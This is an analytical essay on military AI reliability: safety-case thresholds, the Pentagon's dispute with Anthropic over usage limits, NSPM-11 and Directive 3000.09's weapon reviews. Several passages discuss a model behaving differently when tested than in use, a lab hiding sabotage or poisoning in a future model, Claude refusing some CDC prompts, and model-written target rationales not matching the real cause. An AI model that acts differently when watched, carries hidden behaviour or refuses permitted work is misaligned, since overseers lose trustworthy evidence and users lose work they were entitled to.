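Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI labs have kept the vocabulary of safety assurance but skipped the process behind it. A safety case, for example, is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. The safety threshold is set first, and the safety case must then show that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework instead uses the safety case to set targets. They also object to unquantified claims with undefined terms, such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe". A risk official could see a familiar term, assume it carries its usual guarantee, and approve a system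 that has only "a veneer of safety".

As an example of a real threshold, they give the Safety Integrity Levels used in safety-critical engineering, which rate how dependably a protective function, such as an emergency shutdown, works when needed. The first three columns below come from their paper. The last is a calculation of roughly how many independent trials without a failure testers would need to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below the top of the band.

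| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction factor | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | 30,000 |

The risk reduction factor is just the failure probability turned upside down. A shutdown system that fails once in 10,000 demands lets through one accident where there would have been 10,000. To support a SIL 4 claim by testing alone within the Pentagon's 30 days, testers would need to run and judge about 1,000 realistic trials a day without finding a failure, and a substantially different model would need a fresh set. (They could start earlier if the lab gave them access before release.)

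The comparison makes the labs' claims look vague, but it doesn't show how far a given model falls short, because Khlaaf and Myers West don't set a measured failure rate for any frontier model against the table. The levels also don't transfer directly, because they apply to a particular protective function, and an engineer might reasonably put a SIL 3 safeguard around a model that is itself much less dependable. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably welcome that, since they mainly want testers to judge a system for a specific use. They compare general AI benchmarks to certifying a "generic" vehicle, which no aviation authority would do.

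They are less convincing when they dismiss alignment as speculative and as a confusion between what a system is meant to do and the hazards it creates. A model that behaves well in trials and differently in use would make the failure rates they want people to measure unreliable. Traditional safety engineering had little reason to worry about this, because a shutdown valve can't detect that it is being tested. Their claim that neural networks can't solve tasks outside their training data also looks too strong now, though the argument about thresholds doesn't depend on it.

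Events since the paper appeared in April 2025 have partly confirmed Khlaaf and Myers West's fear of lower standards, but they make it harder to blame the labs. Hegseth, speaking as the customer, justified faster deployment by appealing to a race, an argument they had attributed mainly to AI companies and their allies. The two sides may be reinforcing each other, since labs offer undemanding safety evidence and a buyer in a hurry is glad to accept it.

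### Whether speed can make models safer

Defenders of the January strategy can reply that slow deployment has its own dangers. Newer models are often more robust than the ones they replace, so an army that spends a year testing a model may be using a worse one in the meantime. Real users also find problems that testers didn't think of. Hegseth wanted the department to give operators AI, gather feedback "within days not years" and release updates quickly. His modular systems would also make a faulty model easier to replace.

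Some critics, such as Kane and Chaudhry, agree that many of the barriers the Pentagon removed were long overdue for removal, and that testing a system once and then using it indefinitely is obsolete for generative models, which change constantly. But they object that the department expanded its list of frontier vendors for its most highly classified networks from one to eight without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. They add that compressed testing could defeat the strategy's purpose, because operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it.

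The reply depends first on users noticing the errors. Someone will probably spot a wrong date in a travel policy drafted by a model, but an officer reading a summary that omits a friendly patrol has no reason to suspect anything. Hegseth's measures wouldn't necessarily help. He asked for figures on deployment speed, usage and mission impact, and said that usage and mission impact should mainly decide future funding. A popular model with a rare and well-hidden fault could do very well on these measures.

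Someone also has to collect the reports and act on them. The Patriot's friendly fire problem appeared in exercises for years before it killed anyone, so early warning alone achieved little. By February 2026, the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The department also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which Kane and Chaudhry say should have provided evidence that rapid iteration was working. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). This would provide some of what the reply depends on, but in the summer of 2026 the bill's passage was uncertain.

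Finally, learning by use assumes that early mistakes are tolerable. That is reasonable for most of the office work on GenAI.mil, where it may well be the best way to improve a model, but not for targeting. Kane and Chaudhry report that US forces used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. If one in a hundred had been wrong, there would have been about ten bad targets on the first day, before even a feedback process that takes only days could have corrected anything.

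## The Pentagon's case that company restrictions are a reliability risk

An army that uses a company's software to pick a thousand targets a day depends on that company. Commanders can't count on the software if it may refuse a lawful order, or if the company can withdraw or alter it. In the Pentagon's view, such a tool fails mission assurance however well it performs in tests.

### Why a deliberate limit can be worse than a fault

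If a radio fails on one mission in a thousand, a unit that carries two independent radios should lose both on about one mission in a million. A second copy of a model doesn't protect against refusals in this way, because if the maker trained the model to refuse a certain kind of request, copies in every headquarters will tend to refuse it at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The usual remedy is to buy from different makers, but that only helps if the other makers haven't trained their models to refuse the same requests.

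Refusals have already interfered with government work. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A ship's crew under missile attack couldn't wait for a fix the way scientists usually can.

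Hegseth's objection was about authority as well as engineering. In February 2026 he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank that supported the government in court, makes the point more calmly. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the institute's lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

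People who like Anthropic's limits might object to another company's. A future supplier with large interests in China, for example, could forbid the use of its model in defence of Taiwan. Voters can remove a president whose military decisions they dislike, but not a company's directors.

The argument is strongest against a vendor that could interfere during an operation. It is weaker against a vendor that states its limits in advance, because the buyer can plan around them or go elsewhere. Much of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about which of these risks the company posed.

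### The dispute with Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. By January 2026 Claude Gov's usage policy permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't treat these prohibitions as a security risk at the time, and gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

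In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Emil Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began exchanging emails and draft contract language in December. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders told him at a 4 December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If so, an officer with a minute to decide would have had no practical way to get one.

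Relations worsened after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record say Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the company would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

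Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government hasn't disputed, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats seem inconsistent, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

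Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

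Michael's four-page risk memorandum came afterwards, dated 2 March, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Later that week, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove the company's products.

On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which makes it harder to believe that he thought Anthropic was a likely saboteur. A defender of the Pentagon could answer that a deal would have removed the contract term that worried him, but a deal wouldn't have resolved the concern the government's lawyers later raised, that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said.

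### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws to be heard there. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. The administration then removed some of its labels and cleared the way for government employees to keep using Claude, according to PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Together, the two rulings left Anthropic unable to have Pentagon contracts but still able to work for other agencies, according to MeriTalk.

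The California case undermined the Pentagon's most alarming claim. Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic gave evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a finished model after handing it over. It also can't see what users type. To change the model, it must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

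The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticizing it publicly, and that the law in her case dealt with covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open dispute over contract terms. The Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

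The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two to one. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Its case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the risk remained even without an off switch, because Anthropic shapes each new Claude through training and the department can't keep using old models for ever.

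This makes sense as an account of reliability, because a commander whose software stops working faces the same problem whether the supplier is malicious or principled. But it would be a very broad rule for AI companies. Every frontier lab shapes its models' behaviour through training, and a broad reading could treat alignment training as manipulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the law required deceptive intent. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

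Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (the full docket is in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Going into December 2026, Anthropic was still shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain, although Lin had ruled against the wider ban and the boycott.

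### A seller who says the product isn't reliable enough

Anthropic defended one of its two limits with a reliability argument of its own. Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence, but that today's frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous ones, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). He told Michael that the limits came from knowing how these models behaved and failed. Sellers usually talk up their equipment and leave military buyers to look for the weak points, but Anthropic described its models' weak points itself, and the Pentagon didn't want them written into the contract.

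A warning deserves some weight when it costs the seller money, and Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. But the company also had other motives, telling the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had started it. Lin's order cites no measured error rate for Claude in a weapon, so outsiders can't easily judge how far short the model fell.

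Still, some arithmetic makes Amodei's claim plausible. An autonomous weapon system that assessed 10,000 vehicles a day and wrongly attacked one in 10,000 would make about one wrongful attack a day. Showing by testing alone that the error rate was even that low would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, as many as a SIL 4 claim. But Amodei was talking about the models of early 2026, and his objection would no longer apply if someone showed that later models were dependable enough.

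The limit on surveillance has less to do with reliability. Amodei worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and a more reliable model would make that problem worse. The Pentagon can fairly say that Congress should fill gaps in the law. Until Congress does, "any lawful use" includes any surveillance that the law does not yet forbid.

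The Pentagon says it already has a way to make decisions about weapons. Directive 3000.09 sets out an approval process for autonomous weapons and requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. In one email, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of all lawful uses.

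The argument is quite strong. If Claude is as unreliable as Amodei believes, a weapon built around it should fail the review, which makes Anthropic's prohibition redundant. If the weapon passes, the people who tested the whole weapon presumably know more than a company that tested only the model. The practical stakes were also small at the time, since in April the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon was using a frontier model in an autonomous weapon.

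But this assumes that the review would catch the problem. Safety engineers often want two independent checks because each may miss something, and a model's developer may know of failures that a weapons tester wouldn't think to look for. The directive is also department policy, so the Secretary can change it without the defence committees' consent, but must tell them within 30 days.

The Pentagon's confidence in its review is also hard to reconcile with what it told the courts. The government's lawyers argued that AI is so opaque that Anthropic could hide a harmful change in a future model. At the Washington hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Sabotage is harder to find than an accidental flaw because the saboteur tries to hide it, but testers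 who doubt they could find sabotage should still be cautious about certifying the same kind of model to choose targets by itself.

The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The worry about hidden behaviour therefore applies equally to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Alignment researchers have a similar worry, and a department that took it seriously would want every vendor to do more alignment research.

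### What NSPM-11 changes for vendors

In June the White House turned the Pentagon's complaint into policy for all national security agencies. NSPM-11's rule against vendors blocking, disabling or altering systems applies to any company that "possesses the capability" to do so, whatever it intends or promises. A lab could largely satisfy the rule by delivering a finished model and keeping no access, which is roughly how Anthropic supplied Claude Gov. Compliance would be harder for a lab that runs its model on its own servers.

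Usage policies are a less clear case. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy, so the contract would not have stopped Claude from working for an officer who broke it. But a company could sue or decline to supply the next version, and an agency might decide that these options amount to a capability to prevent use.

The ban on unapproved changes benefits safety because test results apply to a particular version of a model and would become obsolete if the vendor quietly replaced it.

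The memorandum's termination clause requires a repeated "pattern of conduct", which the White House doesn't define, so a single refusal probably wouldn't trigger it. Agencies can terminate for default, which treats the company as having broken its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The temporary exceptions can cover operational needs, testing and evaluation, and sharing threat intelligence, and agency heads must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days. An agency could presumably use such an exception to keep a model like Mythos for cyber defence while objecting to its maker's terms.

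Another remedy for unreliable suppliers is to have several. Vincent reports that in September Michael gave another reason for using several, which was that any one model might fall behind. He added that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both.

The more easily the Pentagon can replace a model, the weaker its reliability case against any one company's restrictions. If Anthropic forbids a use of Claude that a commander needs, the commander could use ChatGPT instead. If switching took minutes, the restriction would be an inconvenience rather than a threat to the mission, but the Pentagon's move away from Claude took more than six months. Switching also wouldn't help if every vendor imposed the same limit, so the Pentagon has some reason to want both several suppliers and freedom from their restrictions.

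### The terms that other labs accepted

OpenAI and Google accepted terms that Anthropic wouldn't, but each kept some safeguards. xAI's terms are the least documented, but it presumably accepted "any lawful use" language too, since Hegseth's January order called for it in every AI contract.

| Company | Limits in the contract | Technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before its exclusion | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Alignment training, plus monitoring that could not intervene and whose results Anthropic could not see |
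| OpenAI | Wording against both uses that critics call non-binding, with a restriction on domestic surveillance added after the deal | A safety stack over which OpenAI says it has "full discretion", with cleared staff involved |
| Google | Wording against both uses that critics call non-binding | Safety settings and filters that Google must help adjust at the government's request |
| xAI | Presumably none beyond the law | No public detail |

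The Pentagon mainly removed the vendor's right to decide which lawful uses are acceptable. Technical safeguards survived best at OpenAI. Google's are more fragile because its contract obliges it to help the customer change them.

OpenAI's approach has an advantage over Anthropic's because a filter can block a request when someone makes it, whereas Anthropic had no direct way of knowing whether the military was following the company's usage policy. Amodei nevertheless called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March. He isn't impartial, since he was criticising a rival that had just announced its own Pentagon deal, but there is a technical reason to take his criticism seriously.

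A filter checks the request and the answer, and perhaps some of the surrounding conversation. If someone asks a model whether an image shows a tank or a tractor, the question may look identical whether the answer goes to an officer or straight to a missile. Mass surveillance could likewise consist of millions of searches that each look routine. Filters are much better at catching forbidden content, such as instructions for a nerve agent. Anthropic's two prohibitions concern what people do with the answers, which a filter often can't detect even though a contract can describe it.

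OpenAI may also have more practical power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic ever had. If its safety stack can block requests, and OpenAI can change the stack at will, the company appears to have the kind of capability that NSPM-11 prohibits. The Pentagon may have private assurances or technical arrangements that prevent OpenAI from interrupting operations this way. If it doesn't, an agency that applied the memorandum literally would have to ask OpenAI to freeze the stack or hand over control of it. OpenAI would then lose the strongest safeguard that any of the three labs is known to have kept.

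## What Directive 3000.09 requires and which AI systems it covers

The Pentagon tells companies that want to limit autonomous weapons that it already reviews such weapons itself. The rules for these reviews are in Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012. A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved the latest public version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive puts heavy demands on the weapons it covers, but it doesn't cover most of what the Pentagon does with frontier models. It also binds the department, not its suppliers, so a lab has to provide evidence only if a contract requires it.

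### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

A weapon's category depends on who selects the target, regardless of how advanced its software is. The U.S. Department of Defense defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can call off an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

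Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s, so it was arguably an autonomous weapon, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A drone that used a frontier model to chase one truck through a city would be only semi-autonomous if a soldier had picked the truck. A semi-autonomous weapon may also find possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator selects and choose when to fire.

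A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether the operator's original choice still covers each attack.

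The same hardware can also count as either autonomous or semi-autonomous. Anduril, an American defence company, makes Altius drones that can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to approve each strike. Under the directive, a weapon with both modes generally needs the reviews for autonomous weapons, and commanders need specific approval before they use a semi-autonomous weapon autonomously. But whether a weapon needs those reviews depends largely on how the department intends it to function, so a drone that can pick its own targets might not be reviewed if the department doesn't plan to use that capability.

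### The belief in a "human in the loop"

Many people think the directive requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves every attack. Pentagon officials sometimes describe it this way. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), one official cites the directive to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

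Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which need not mean manual control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). People can exercise judgement when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon. For example, a commander might establish that only enemy vehicles are in a stretch of desert, then send an autonomous drone to attack armoured vehicles there for two hours. Nobody would have to look at each vehicle before the drone attacked it. The *Defense Primer* also states that US policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

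The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. In 2018 the US government called it a flexible term, because the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. This flexibility is reasonable, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile while those planning an air strike have days. But it leaves testers without a clear standard. The directive sets no minimum decision time and no maximum number of targets per operator.

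### Tests for all covered weapons, senior reviews for some

Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through verification, validation and realistic testing, however the department buys them. Testers must check that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts, and must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator.

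The directive also makes MIL-STD-882E, the safety standard the hazard grid comes from, part of the design rules for these weapons. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI also apply, and they call for AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses. Khlaaf and Myers West want something close to this for frontier models.

The directive's definition of failure covers much more than malfunctions. It includes failures caused by human error, jamming, decoys, faulty code and tampering in the supply chain, and would presumably include a model refusing to fire when its operator wanted it to. The Defense Department doesn't expect designers to reduce risk by building weapons that never engage a target.

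Once a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, the directive requires appropriate tests of any later changes to make sure that critical safety features still work. If a change gives the weapon a new operating state, testers must examine its behaviour in that state. This requirement suits conventional weapons, because their engineers can list states such as searching, tracking and attacking. Engineers have no such list for a new language model, which could behave differently from the previous model in any situation.

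Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the development review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the fielding review. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, now holds the research post, so he would help decide whether a weapon built around a frontier model could enter development. The operational test office advises the reviewers through a working group but has no vote.

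Before development, the reviewers mostly check designs and plans. For instance, the design must account for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and lawyers must have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, the reviewers check that tests have assessed the weapon's reliability in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in its data or surroundings that could make it fail.

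The directive sets no maximum failure rate, so a lab can't learn from it how reliable its model must be. It requires reliability to meet a "sufficient standard" in light of what an unintended attack could do. The research under secretary is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews, though not from testing:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode.
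- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks by hitting objects such as missiles.
- Operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles in the same way.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify for the exemption as a supervised defensive weapon. The exemption makes sense when a missile is seconds away, but a defensive weapon aimed at objects can still kill people, as Patriot batteries did in 2003.

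In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can also waive the senior reviews. By its wording, the waiver doesn't extend to the tests.

### One model with three jobs

Suppose the Army licenses a language model and uses it to draft reports, to rank targets for an officer, and to select and engage targets from aboard a drone. Ranking has two rows in the table because how the directive applies depends on whether the software is part of a weapon. The last row is for a defensive version of the drone.

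| Job | Category under the directive | Senior reviews | What the lab must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts reports | Not a weapon system, so outside the directive | None | Nothing |
| Ranks targets in separate software | Probably outside the directive | None | Nothing |
| Ranks targets as part of a weapon's own controls | Semi-autonomous weapon | None, but officials must document the exemption | Whatever the contract requires for the Army's tests |
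| Selects and attacks targets aboard a drone | Autonomous weapon | Before development and before fielding | Whatever the contract requires for the tests and both reviews |
| Selects and intercepts drones attacking a base, under supervision | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | None, but officials must document the exemption | Whatever the contract requires for the Army's tests |

Excluding report drafting is easy to justify for travel policies, but harder for the summary that omits a friendly patrol, since that omission could get soldiers killed even if every weapon works properly. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 may fill some of this gap. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, it requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses. The framework could apply to all three jobs, but its value depends on what the department decides to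 assess.

Ranking is the hardest case. If the model sits in separate software and gives an officer a list, the department can call it a decision-support system, not a weapon. If the model is part of a missile launcher's controls, the launcher is a semi-autonomous weapon and needs the full set of tests. The directive takes its definition of a weapon system from the Pentagon's general dictionary. The same model, making the same mistakes, could therefore undergo realistic combat testing or none, depending on whether officials count it as part of the weapon.

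In both versions, the officer's decision keeps the model out of the autonomous category, even if the officer barely looks at the list. US forces used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first day of the Iran campaign, or one every 86 seconds. Ten officers sharing them equally and working without a break would have had about 14 minutes for each. That might be enough for a tank in the open, but not for a building that may have changed use. Early in the war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data (NOTUS doesn't attribute the error to a model). Realistic tests of a ranking system could include such outdated records, but the directive doesn't require these tests for separate software.

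The drone is the use that Anthropic refused to allow, and it faces the directive's strictest requirements. The Army would need the lab's help to make its case to the reviewers. The directive calls for technology and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, but labs usually keep their training data and methods confidential. A lab that wanted this business might have to show military testers more of its work than it otherwise would.

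Replacing the drone's model could require another pair of senior reviews if the new algorithms differ so much that the weapon falls outside the original approval. It would be very hard to complete both reviews and new testing within the 30 days that Hegseth wants for deploying new models. His strategy doesn't exempt weapons, though he may have had office software in mind.

(A model that breaks into enemy networks is exempt even if it picks its own targets, because the directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. That is a large omission now that frontier models such as Mythos are strong at cyber warfare.)

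The directive's rules that could require the most from a lab apply to a use for which there was no public evidence as of April 2026. AI is already being used to rank targets, but that use can fall outside those rules. The Pentagon argues that its own review makes company limits redundant, but that argument doesn't cover separate targeting software, which may get no review under the directive.

### The public record of reviews

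In March 2019, more than six years after Carter issued the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had needed a senior review. The department has been less forthcoming since the 2023 revision. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, officials repeatedly declined to discuss any particular weapon. One department expert said that the new process had started but was classified.

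The early absence of reviews may mean that the United States built no weapon that qualified, or that the exemptions covered everything it built, including defensive systems such as the Phalanx gun. Either way, outsiders can't infer from it whether the reviewers are strict. There is no public record of a weapon that they rejected or sent back for more tests, whereas the operational test office published its criticisms of the Patriot for years. A lab therefore can't learn from past cases what evidence would satisfy the reviewers.

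Congress requires notice of changes to the directive and has ordered annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* also requires that the defence committees be notified of any waiver within 30 days. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, though the Secretary may add a classified annex. These rules make a waiver hard to hide from Congress, but the section doesn't require anyone to publish the notice, so a waiver is fairly easy to keep from the public.

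### The revision due in September 2026

In NSPM-11, the White House gave Secretary Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. By early December there was no public sign that he had issued the update, so nobody outside government can say what, if anything, changed. He may have missed the deadline or kept the new text private, although the defence committees should have had notice of any change.

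The instructions could have led to looser or stricter rules, because the update has to be consistent with the memorandum's whole policy, which calls both for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for reliable, controllable systems and rigorous testing. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about an update because he trusted the military to put reliability first. He knows the process better than most, but he is also judging his own work.

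Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, was more worried. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems. He also asked about protecting civilians in countries that host US forces, briefing allies, and having staff to deal with civilian harm.

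Two of Gallego's questions concerned deliberate manipulation. An enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied soldiers or local civilians, hoping the host country would restrict American bases. That is a military reason for caution even for people who don't share the labs' views on safety. Gallego had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS about a week later, although his deadline hadn't passed.

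Outside experts focused on the definitions. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile. They think the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs the drones should count too. Their definition would cover any "agent", in a munition or command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

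The proposal would close a gap in the directive, which a company could otherwise avoid by putting all the decision-making in command-centre software and having each drone follow its orders. But it would do less to cover target ranking than Bondar and Mande suggest. They write that the directive would then cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, yet their formal definition still excludes software that waits for an officer's approval. Besides adding checks, they want the military to experiment with autonomy much sooner.

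Just Security recommends smaller changes, in which the Pentagon would explain how tightly an operator must define a group of targets and which of its categories covers AI agents that plan and carry out several steps. This would settle the case of the scattered tanks and might settle ranking too. It would also help labs, which now have to guess whether a customer's use of their model will count as part of a weapon.

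The Pentagon is building an organisation to use such weapons. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Project officials planned to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December. They wrote that Hegseth can delegate his existing authorities if Congress doesn't act.

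### The Senate's plan to write the reviews into law

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a version of the review process in its draft defence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. The process would be harder for a Secretary to change if it were set by law rather than by directive. According to Liang, the draft would also set testing criteria and put the operational test office in charge of ensuring that weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

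The draft goes further than the directive on what operators must be able to do: supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. This last requirement could be difficult for a language model to meet, because the reason it writes for choosing a target may not be what produced the choice.

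The draft would ban using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not using it in nuclear targeting. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would also bar lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS objects that the draft doesn't explain what such judgement would look like. The list of controls addresses part of that objection, but an officer could have all of them and still approve targets without thinking.

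The committee's text largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which would fill more of the directive's gaps than the think tanks' proposals would. The version released by the U.S. Senate (2026) covers any autonomous weapon or "artificial intelligence capability" that the department uses, with some exemptions, and sorts them by the human judgement needed to reduce risks to soldiers and civilians. Level 1 would include systems that pose little or no risk to life if they fail, and Level 2 would include those that pose a moderate or high risk. Under this approach, the target-ranking model would need a category even if it were separate from any weapon, and the model that summarises artillery reports might too.

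The committee's draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. That may improve the draft's chances of passing, since Republicans on the committee accepted the provisions into the main text and the Pentagon could hardly describe them as an attempt to ban its weapons.

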